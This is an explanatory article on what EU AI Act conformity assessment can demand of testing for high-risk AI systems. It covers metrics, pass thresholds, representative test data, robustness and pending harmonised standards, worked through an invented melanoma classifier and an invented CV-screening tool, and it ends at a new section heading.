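# Testing high-risk AI systems for the conditions they will meet in use: what EU conformity assessment can reasonably demand

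## What the AI Act requires and who checks it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI systems. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies in stages and will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act bans a few uses outright. Its strictest product rules apply to *high-risk AI systems*. A system can be high-risk either because it belongs to a product, such as a medical device, toy or lift, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate, or because it serves one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and border control.

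Anyone who wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU must first test it against performance measures and pass marks that they have chosen in advance. The Act does not set the pass marks, list the inputs a test must include, or specify how rare a failure must be. Companies have to make these choices themselves, and someone then has to judge whether the choices are good enough.

### How EU product law works

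The AI Act follows a legal design that the EU has used for many kinds of product since the mid-1980s. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, write general goals, called *essential requirements*, into the law. Experts in the European standardisation organisations then supply the technical detail, such as loads, tolerances and test methods. A European standard that the Commission has requested for this purpose is a *harmonised standard*. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence against it.

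Companies don't have to use the standard. If they don't follow it in full, Article 17(1)(e) of the AI Act only requires them to set out what they will do instead. Following a standard is usually the cheaper and safer way to comply, but the standards for high-risk AI are running late. Until they arrive, companies and assessors have to work from the general wording of the law, which was not written as a test protocol.

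Before a product is sold, a *conformity assessment* shows whether it meets the requirements. Depending on the product, either the manufacturer or an independent organisation carries out the assessment. The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file, which the maker of a high-risk AI system must keep for ten years, and can force a non-compliant product off the market.

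### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A *deployer* is whoever uses the system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. Both definitions come from Article 3. Last summer's amendments did not change them, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

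Two invented products illustrate the roles. The first is a melanoma classifier that a company sells to general practices. A doctor photographs a mole with a phone, and if the software flags it as a suspected melanoma, the doctor refers the patient to a dermatologist. The company is the provider and the practice is the deployer. The software can miss a melanoma or raise a false alarm. Missing a melanoma is worse, though many false alarms would also do harm.

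The second product is a CV-screening tool, which scores each job application against a vacancy so that a recruiter sees the highest scores first. The software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds the tool for its own use is both. A rejected applicant never does the job, so the tool's score cannot be checked the way a biopsy checks the classifier's result for a mole.

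Almost every testing duty refers back to the *intended purpose*, which is the use, context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. The provider therefore controls much of what it has to test. A company that limits its classifier to adults, and to photographs that clinic staff take in good light, has less to test than one that sets no such limits. But the definition covers what the provider says in promotional and sales material, as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. If the provider promises results on any skin with any phone in a brochure, it can't narrow the purpose in the manual.

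*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A patient might borrow the clinic's login and photograph a mole in a dim bathroom, or a recruiter might use a tool meant for ranking software engineers on applications from nurses. Article 9 requires the provider to estimate the risks of such misuse, but it requires consistent performance only for the intended purpose. An assessor who wants bathroom photographs in the test set therefore has to argue from the risk analysis. The provider could reply, with some justification, that a clear warning deals with the risk better than a test would.

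### The testing duties, in the order a provider meets them

The core rules are paragraphs 6 to 8 of Article 9, which covers risk management. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, dated 27 July 2026, has no amendments marked.

Under paragraph 6, testing should help the provider find the right measures against risk, and it "shall ensure" that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements. Testing cannot literally ensure this. It can provide evidence that a classifier performs consistently, but it can't make the classifier do so, and no finite set of photographs rules out a failure on the next one. The requirement is sensibly read as a demand for enough evidence to support the claim, which leaves open how much is enough.

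Paragraph 7 allows but does not require providers to include trials in real-world conditions in their testing, following the procedure in Article 60. Article 60 originally covered only Annex III systems, but the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, now extends it to most Annex I products too. The melanoma company could therefore try its software in working clinics before sale, though it would still have to follow any rules on trials in medical device law.

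Paragraph 8 requires providers to test as appropriate during development, and in any event before the system goes on the market. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the intended purpose. A metric is a measure of performance, such as the share of melanomas that the software flags. A threshold is the value of that metric that decides whether the system passes. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but the word makes sense for a classifier. Unlike a lift cable, which either holds the test load or snaps, a classifier will get some photographs right and others wrong, so its pass mark has to be a rate, such as flagging at least 95% of melanomas.

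The word "prior" should stop a provider from running the test and then declaring its score to be the target, but it is less clear how far it does so. Testing goes on throughout development, so a company could spend a year running informal tests, learn that its model finds about 91% of melanomas, and then set a threshold of 90% for the official test. Technically, that threshold was set before the test. The other half of the sentence gives an assessor a stronger basis for objecting, because the company chose a number it knew it could reach rather than one based on what patients and doctors need from the software.

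Paragraph 5 requires that, after the provider's measures, the remaining risk from each hazard and from the system overall "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgement. The provider has to make it first, because nobody else is present when it makes its design decisions.

Article 10(3) sets the same standard for training, validation and test data. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and the provider must keep errors and gaps out of them "to the best extent possible". The Commission's first draft, in 2021, required data to be representative, error-free and complete, without qualification. No real data set meets that description, so the softer wording was probably unavoidable. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system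 is meant to be used. The relevant characteristics are mainly skin tone and age for the classifier, and at least sex, age and ethnic background for the CV tool.

Article 10(3) allows data sets to have the required characteristics either individually or in combination. A company might have many photographs of dark skin in its training set and hardly any in its test set, and argue that the two sets together are representative. The wording seems to permit this, but the test would then give almost no information about how the software performs on dark skin. Article 3 defines testing data as data for an *independent* evaluation that confirms expected performance, so an assessor can reasonably insist that the test set be representative by itself.

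Article 10(4) also requires data sets to take account, "to the extent required by the intended purpose", of what is particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. Photographs taken with a fixed camera in a specialist hospital differ from those taken in a busy general practice. CVs also differ between countries. German applicants often attach a photograph and Irish applicants usually don't, so a tool tested only on Irish applications has been tested on only one country's conventions.

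The amendments left these two paragraphs unchanged. They moved the rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10(5), which older guides cite as the legal basis, to Article 4a. The rule still treats such use as an exception and allows it only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. This matters for the CV tool because a provider can hardly check whether its scores disadvantage an ethnic group without some information about who belongs to it. Under Article 10(6), a high-risk system that was not trained on data, such as a CV filter running on hand-written rules, must still meet the standards for test data.

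The last of the three articles, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here roughly means maintaining performance when the input or the environment changes or something goes wrong. The provider must declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels, so the melanoma company can't give a single accuracy figure without disclosing that bad lighting may affect it.

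Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks, including tampering with training data and designing inputs to cause the model to make a mistake. The defences must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Some products also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. Under a new Article 42(3), those that meet the conditions in that law count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

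The qualifying words set different requirements. Under Article 15(1), the level must be "appropriate", so a provider need not go further once the level suits the purpose, and the dispute will be about where that level lies. "As possible" sets no such limit. Read literally, it would oblige a company to make every improvement that technology allows, whatever the cost, and nobody builds products that way. Article 8(1) softens this a little, since providers comply with all these requirements in light of the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 74* shows that the preamble to the Act uses the same two criteria for appropriate performance. Whether data are "sufficiently representative" is probably best judged by the claim that the provider wants to make. A company that claims equal accuracy on all skin tones needs more photographs,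 from more kinds of people, than one that makes a narrower claim.

### Two routes to assessment

There are two basic procedures for checking whether the provider has met these requirements. One is *internal control*, under Annex VI, in which the provider assesses itself and no outsider sees the test results before the product goes on sale. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

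Under Annex VII, a *notified body* reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. It can obtain access to the training and test data and require more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. On paper, this gives it strong authority, since a provider whose test set contains forty melanomas, for example, can't simply insist that forty is enough.

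The conformity assessment route depends on the kind of system. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rules for Annex III systems, and the 2026 amendments rewrote the rules for Annex I systems.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (including recruitment) | The provider, under Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
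| Annex III, point 1, in other cases | A notified body, under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A (including medical devices) | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, with the AI requirements as part of the same assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Annex I also has a Section B, which covers cars, aircraft and, since the amendments, machinery. The laws specific to these products are supposed to incorporate requirements equivalent to the AI Act's testing duties, which do not bind the products directly.

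The CV tool is in the first row. Annex III has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task, but the CV tool probably doesn't qualify. A system that profiles people is always high-risk under Article 6(3), and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job looks very much like profiling. The firm that built the tool also sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result.

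In the preamble to the original Act, the legislators explained that they limited outside assessment of Annex III systems, at least to begin with, because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and the risks in Annex III are of another kind. The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to these systems, after weighing how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Until then, the outside check comes after sale, if a market surveillance authority asks the provider to demonstrate conformity.

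The melanoma classifier belongs in the last row. An Annex I system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs third-party assessment under the law that covers it. The classifier is itself a medical device, and under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into a class that requires a notified body. Article 43(3) of the AI Act, in the version on EUR-Lex, makes the AI requirements part of the medical device assessment, so the company does not need a second assessor. It also gives the notified body the main powers in Annex VII, including those over data and extra tests.

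### Finding a notified body

That arrangement depends on having enough notified bodies with the right competence. It is unclear how many have been designated under the AI Act so far, and the signs are not encouraging. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in 2025, it listed delays in designating assessment bodies among the problems with implementing the Act. In October of that year, Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, warned that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could hold back the whole law (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). Only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members want the designation, according to a panel moderator from Philips cited in RAPS's *Euro Convergence*. A panellist from BSI, a large notified body, pointed to thin guidance and difficulty recruiting competent staff. These reports are secondhand and come from an industry with its own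 interests, but they are consistent with the Commission's account.

The amendments are meant to ease the shortage. Bodies that already assess medical devices may also assess compliance with the AI requirements if their existing designation covered certain points of independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new list of codes will define what each body may assess. To assess the melanoma classifier, a body would need the code for medical devices and very likely the one for AI systems that process images and video.

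The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from entry into force. It would therefore end in January 2028, before the AI duties for medical devices begin in August 2028. Article 43(3) itself sets no end date, so a body with a pending application can perhaps carry on. A cautious manufacturer would still ask its notified body about the gap well before then.

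### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council explained the delay by pointing to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

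If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can also keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A melanoma classifier that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without any test under Article 9, although medical device law would still apply to it. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities are meant to use.

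The rules for the classifier may change again before they apply. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for Annex I systems where the product's own law gives equivalent or higher protection, and the Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. At the end of 2025, the Commission also proposed a simpler regime for medical devices (Morgan Lewis, *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026). One part of the proposal would move the AI provisions for devices from the AI Act into medical device law, which Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science in Dresden, told Medical Device Network he had not entirely expected. The July 2026 amendments did not do this, and medical devices stayed in Section A. If the proposal becomes law, the melanoma company's testing duties will be in a different regulation, but it will still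 have to show that its software finds melanomas in the photographs that doctors actually take.

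## What counts as an appropriate level of performance

Before testing, the melanoma company has to decide what counts as a failure, which metric will summarise the failures, and what value of that metric is good enough. The AI Act leaves all three decisions to the provider. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Accuracy there means a system's ability to perform the task it exists for, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), its request for the European standardisation organisations to write standards for the Act. The Commission distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", the share of all answers that are correct, which is only one possible metric.

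Annex IV to the Act requires providers to list their metrics in the technical documentation and explain why these suit the system. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) divide the work behind such an explanation into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them against each other, measuring them, and setting thresholds. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each looks technical but also determines which errors matter most and who bears the risk. Their running example is also a melanoma detector, so their argument is easy to work through with numbers.

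### What counts as a failure

The obvious failure is a melanoma that the software doesn't flag, but the company still has to decide how to determine the right answer for each photograph. A pathologist's report can establish that a mole was a melanoma. But doctors rarely remove moles that look harmless, so many photographs are labelled benign based on a doctor's opinion, or because nothing had happened a year later.

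The software also rejects photographs that are too blurred to assess. Suppose it receives photographs of 100 melanomas, rejects 10 and flags 85 of the other 90. If the company excludes the rejected photographs, the software finds 94% of melanomas. If the company counts them as failures, the software finds 85%. Counting every rejection as a missed cancer would be harsh, because a doctor can usually take a second photograph. Both figures are honest, though, and an assessor can fairly ask for both.

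### Selecting a metric

Suppose 2 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas and the rest are benign. A program that labels every lesion benign is 99.8% accurate but misses both melanomas.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use this arithmetic to question a real skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. In the headline of the news story they cite, the figure is for accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may mean that 99.8% of the app's all-clears are correct. The program that always answers "benign" also scores 99.8% on that measure, so on either reading the figure doesn't show how good the app is.

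Other metrics show that the program is useless. *Recall* is the share of actual melanomas that the software flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of melanomas and the share of benign lesions that the software classifies correctly, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The table compares the program with two invented settings of the melanoma classifier, on 10,000 lesions of which 20 are melanomas.

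| | Always "benign" | Selective setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 200 | 998 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| Precision | nothing flagged | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 89% | 92.5% |
| F1 score (explained below) | 0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |

The program that finds nothing has the highest accuracy, and the setting that finds the most melanomas has the lowest. A provider that declared only accuracy would technically meet the duty to name a metric, but could hardly justify the choice.

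### Balancing one metric against another

The selective and cautious settings could belong to the same model. A classifier typically gives each photograph a score, and the company picks the cut-off above which the software flags it. Lowering the cut-off finds more melanomas but causes more false alarms. Another common metric, the AUROC, doesn't depend on the cut-off. It measures how often a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. This is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how the software performs at the one cut-off doctors have to work with.

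Developers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A larger β gives recall more weight, and β = 1 gives the F1 score in the table. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is non-linear, so an outsider will struggle to work out afterwards which priorities an F-score reflects. In the invented figures, for example, the selective setting still scores higher at a β of 5, although it misses four melanomas in twenty and that β appears to favour finding them strongly. The cautious setting scores higher only once β exceeds about 14.

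A plain count is easier to argue about. Compared with the selective setting, the cautious setting finds three more melanomas and causes 798 more false alarms, or 266 for each extra melanoma. It is the better setting only if missing a melanoma is worse than 266 unnecessary referrals, with the anxiety and clinic time they involve.

As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, using any such factor assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. But a company that picks a cut-off has already weighted one error against the other, whether or not anyone calculated the weight. It seems better to write that weight down so that a dermatologist or an assessor can dispute it.

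This is also a reason to report recall and precision separately. Annex IV already requires separate accuracy figures for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the same reasoning may apply to separate metrics. The company would still have to balance recall against precision, but setting a threshold for each would show how it did so.

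### Measuring the metric

The same software can have very different precision on different test sets. Melanomas are rare, so a company might reasonably build a test set with 500 melanomas and 500 benign lesions. At the cautious setting, the classifier would flag about 475 of the melanomas and 50 of the benign lesions, so its precision would be 90%. Among the 10,000 lesions in the table, its precision was 1.9%, with the same recall. A company that puts 90% in its instructions for use would badly mislead doctors unless it also gives the test set's mix of cases.

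A test set therefore has to represent the cases that the software will meet. Developers commonly use *stratified sampling*, dividing the data so that each part contains the same proportions of, for example, men and women or melanomas and benign lesions. This gets harder with each added property. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 48 groups, so a test set with 480 melanomas would have only ten per group even if they were spread evenly. Developers often settle for balancing each property separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that results for combinations, such as black women, can then be unreliable without anyone noticing.

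Several photographs may also come from one patient. If some are in the training data and others in the test set, the test partly measures how well the software recognises skin from its training data. Splitting the data by patient gives a better idea of performance on new patients, but makes it harder to balance properties that vary between photographs.

Finally, a score from one test set is an estimate. *Bootstrapping* is a common way to show its uncertainty. The developer redraws many test sets from the original one, repeating some photographs and omitting others, and records how much the score varies. This can understate the uncertainty when there are few melanomas. If the classifier found all 20 in the original set, recall will be 100% in every redrawn set, and the apparent uncertainty will be zero.

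### Setting the threshold

Dermatologists differ in skill, so a requirement that the software do as well as a human has to specify whether the comparison is with an average dermatologist or the best one. The software may also have higher recall than dermatologists but lower precision.

The right comparison depends on the job the software does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. Software that replaced those checks would have to outperform the dermatologists. A lower level of performance could be acceptable for software that sorts patients by urgency or only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They also note an argument that AI should sometimes have to outperform people because its decisions are harder to contest.

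The melanoma classifier in this example advises a general practitioner on whether to refer a patient, so the natural comparison is with what the practitioner would have done alone. But a doctor who was worried about a mole may be reassured if the software advises against referral, and the two together could then miss a melanoma that the doctor alone would have caught. A performance threshold for the software alone can't rule this out, so the company would also need some evidence about doctors using it.

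Two further decisions can turn a pass into a fail. The first is whether every group has to reach the threshold. Suppose the software finds 174 of 180 melanomas on light skin and 16 of 20 on dark skin. Overall recall is 95%, which meets a 95% threshold, but recall on dark skin is only 80%. Twenty cases are also too few to estimate the true figure precisely. The second decision is how to treat uncertainty. If the threshold is 90% and the measured recall is 93%, with a plausible range of 88% to 97%, the company must have decided in advance whether the estimate or the bottom of the range has to reach the threshold. When the error is a missed cancer, the bottom of the range seems more defensible.

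### The state of the art as a yardstick

One external reference point in the AI Act is the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In the European Commission's standardisation request, this means a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. It doesn't mean the best system anyone has built, as it might in everyday English, and it doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental.

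A record score in a new paper therefore doesn't set the level the melanoma company must reach. But if several devices on the market find 95% of melanomas with a similar number of false alarms, the company will struggle to defend 85%. A level that was appropriate at launch may also look poor three years later. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that providers must therefore regularly reassess the appropriate level of robustness.

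The state of the art is a weak yardstick because a whole industry can perform badly. If every available classifier missed a third of melanomas on dark skin, a new one that did the same would match the state of the art. An assessor would then have to rely on Article 9, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable regardless of what competitors achieve.

### When nobody knows the right answer

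Everything so far assumes that someone can eventually establish whether a lesion was a melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues chose their example partly because it has labels giving the true diagnosis, and they acknowledge that other tasks are often more complex. The CV-screening tool shows why this assumption matters.

The provider of a tool that shortlists job applicants could score it against the decisions of past recruiters. Suppose recruiters shortlisted 100 of 1,000 applicants and the tool's top 100 includes 80 of them. Its recall is 80%, but the 20 people it left out may be the tool's mistakes or the recruiters'. If a second team of recruiters, choosing from the same applicants, agreed with the first on only 60 names, the tool's recall would mostly reflect how well it had learned the first team's preferences, including any prejudices.

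Later job performance can be measured only for applicants who were hired, so it is a weaker standard than it appears. A test based on it leaves out the good applicants whom recruiters wrongly rejected, who are the people a better tool would find. Managers' ratings of the people who were hired are also opinions.

Some tests can be run without knowing the right answer. A tester can alter something in a CV that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name or the file format, and check whether the score changes. The provider can also compare how often applicants from different groups reach the top of the list. These tests can reveal serious faults and are worth demanding. But a tool that gives every applicant 50 points would pass all of them, just as the program that always answers "benign" passes an accuracy test.

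The CV firm can make a more modest claim, since a better metric won't solve this problem. A test can support the claim that the product "ranks applications much as this employer's recruiters would", but "finds the best candidates" would at least require evidence about people who never got the job. Article 9 requires a metric and a probabilistic threshold for this product too. An assessor can reasonably insist that the firm state what its metric measures agreement with, and that its brochure promise no more than that.

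### Robustness of what, and to what

Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of robustness. A widely used definition in international standards is the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No system meets this definition if it is taken literally. A melanoma classifier, for example, cannot assess a lesion from a photo taken with the lens cap on.

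*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes robustness a usable concept by splitting it into two questions. "Robustness of what" is the aspect of performance that should stay stable, such as recall, and "robustness to what" is the kind of change the system should withstand, such as poor light. A system is robust to a stated kind of change if it performs similarly with and without that change. On this view, a provider can claim only that a particular metric is robust to particular changes, within a stated tolerance.

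Tamponi and colleagues name three things that determine which changes matter: the use case, the data and the model. For the melanoma classifier, the use case includes hurried staff and different phones. Its data are images, so the relevant changes include blur, noise and odd colours. A tester of the CV tool would instead try spelling mistakes, substituted words and changes of style. The model matters because some architectures are more sensitive than others to the same disturbance. They consider deliberate manipulation a serious concern for some systems, such as self-driving cars, and hardly relevant to others, such as an epidemiologist's forecasts of how a virus will spread.

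ISO/IEC 24029-3, a planned international standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, addresses how to turn this into a pass mark. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft for comment in December 2025. Under a rule in the draft, the tester measures performance under expected conditions and again under changed conditions, and the system passes if the drop is smaller than a threshold set before the assessment. If the classifier finds 95% of melanomas in good light and 89% in poor light, the drop is 6 percentage points. The classifier passes if the company set the threshold at 8 points, but fails if the company set it at 5.

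The draft has similar rules for other kinds of test. A tester can apply a known disturbance to many inputs and measure how often the output changes when it shouldn't, or estimate the probability that the system violates a robustness requirement. Either result must be below a limit set beforehand. For two more mathematical methods, the draft gives no pass mark and recommends them only for comparing models.

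The rule based on performance drops is sensible but incomplete. A classifier that finds 60% of melanomas in any light has a drop of zero, and so does a program that always answers "benign". Passing therefore means little unless the system also meets a minimum level of performance under the changed conditions.

The result also depends heavily on the metric, as Nolte and colleagues point out. Suppose poor light reduces the number of melanomas found at the cautious setting from 19 to 12, while false alarms stay at 998. Recall falls by 35 percentage points, but accuracy falls by only 0.07 percentage points, because almost all the lesions are benign and the software classifies those as before. A company that measured robustness by accuracy could report that lighting makes practically no difference.

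The draft doesn't fix the size of the permitted drop. The provider must base it on the task, the context, existing knowledge and good practice, and justify it in writing. A provider that sets no threshold at the outset must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation", so it may look at how the system performs before deciding what to require of it. A realistic threshold requires some knowledge of what is achievable, but letting the provider see results first leaves the same loophole as the word "prior" in Article 9.

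### Where Article 15 is unclear

Even a provider with good metrics would face open legal questions. Nolte and colleagues find several in the wording of Article 15 that affect testing.

It is unclear how the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of robustness fits with its demand that systems be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues read the second phrase as spelling out the first, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. They temper this by pointing to Article 9, which accepts some remaining risk and a balance between requirements. They acknowledge that their reading oddly makes the wording stricter about accidents than about attacks, against which systems only have to be "resilient". They suggest as an explanation that a provider has more control over accidents than over what outsiders try to do.

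The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity is also inconsistent across sources. The AI Act assigns unintended causes to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, and the ISO/IEC draft includes deliberately misleading inputs under the term. A robustness report that follows the draft could therefore mix evidence for two legal duties, and an assessor would have to separate it.

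Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistency could mean that a metric varies little over time, though they note that some variation is unavoidable and that how much is tolerable depends on context. Low variance can't be enough, because software that missed half of all melanomas every month would meet that standard. The lifecycle might begin with design or only with use. Article 2(8) exempts systems from these requirements during development, except in real-world trials, but "lifecycle" may still imply that providers should consider the requirements when designing a system.

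The Act regulates systems, whereas most research tests models. The melanoma product combines a model with a camera, an app that crops and compresses the photograph, a quality check and a screen that shows the result. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires each component to be assessed and the overall result to be derived from those assessments. Testing components helps to find faults, but it seems a weak basis for the overall figure. If the quality check wrongly rejects 4% of melanoma photographs and the model flags 95% of the rest, the product finds about 91%, assuming the rejected melanomas were no easier or harder than the others. Doctors receive the whole product's answer, so the company should also test the whole product against its threshold.

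### What the standards settle so far

The Commission wanted harmonised standards on all this by 31 August 2025, but it never expected them to set a performance threshold for every product. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 briefing from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says it might be impossible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for each system. It calls instead for general requirements that would make providers demonstrate that their choices were appropriate. Under the standardisation request, providers must similarly select, declare and reliably measure their metrics, with specific metrics for certain kinds of system "where justified".

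Only one standard in the series, EN 18286:2026, has legal effect so far. CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations writing the standards, published it in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to run its development and checks, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

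That citation gives companies a narrow presumption of conformity. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17. That article is about the provider's organisation, so a company can follow the standard faithfully and still sell a classifier that misses too many melanomas. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes an annex to each cited standard that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, which assessors can use to check what the standard covers.

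The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, deals more directly with thresholds. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text put out for comment in May 2026, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It includes a process for setting the criteria and an annex on setting them for interference with fundamental rights, which could help the CV firm. The melanoma company would have to decide for itself how many missed cancers are tolerable, and write down that number and the reasons for it.

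The standards on accuracy and robustness are furthest behind. At the start of 2026, CEN and CENELEC planned to cover both in one document, prEN 18229-2, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reported. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité, showed that number for a draft on transparency. DIN, the German standards institute, now has accuracy and robustness as separate projects. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both part 4, on accuracy, and part 5, on robustness. The drafters may be able to reuse earlier text, but the first duties for high-risk systems apply less than sixteen months later, in December 2027. The Commission's request expires even sooner, in February 2027, under its 2025 terms.

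| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, open for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Under development, July 2026 |
| EN 18229, parts 4 and 5 | Accuracy, robustness | Projects begun in August 2026 |
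| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; quality of data sets | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical tests of robustness | Draft of December 2025; final publication unconfirmed |

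It is unclear whether ISO and IEC have published the final version of 24029-3. Portail Qualité lists the 24029 series as published but doesn't name the parts, so it may mean only the earlier ones, which were already out. Publication would give the melanoma company a respectable method to cite, but there would be no presumption of conformity unless the Commission also cited a European version. The standard covers only neural networks, so it wouldn't help with every product. A CV tool, for example, may use another kind of model.

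The most relevant document for the melanoma company may be prEN 18281, since the company's software analyses images. The CV firm can look to ISO/IEC 23282, a planned international standard on evaluating language-processing systems, which was also still under development in July. Both may narrow the choice of metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific documents will specify how to weigh one harm against another, so the melanoma company will probably still have to justify its own judgement about whether one missed melanoma is worse than 266 unnecessary referrals.

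## The range of inputs a system will meet in use

A pass mark means little until the company specifies which inputs it applies to. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a system that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised a customer 90% accuracy in Germany. Two experienced testers choose 1,000 pictures each. One picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, while the other picks 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. The product passes one test and fails the other, although neither tester measured incorrectly. With Germany's mix of roughly three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

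Both testers ignored the *operational distribution*, which is the inputs and conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. The AI Act doesn't use this term, but Article 10 requires test data to be "sufficiently representative", and nobody can judge that without some idea of what the data should represent.

### What the operational distribution is not

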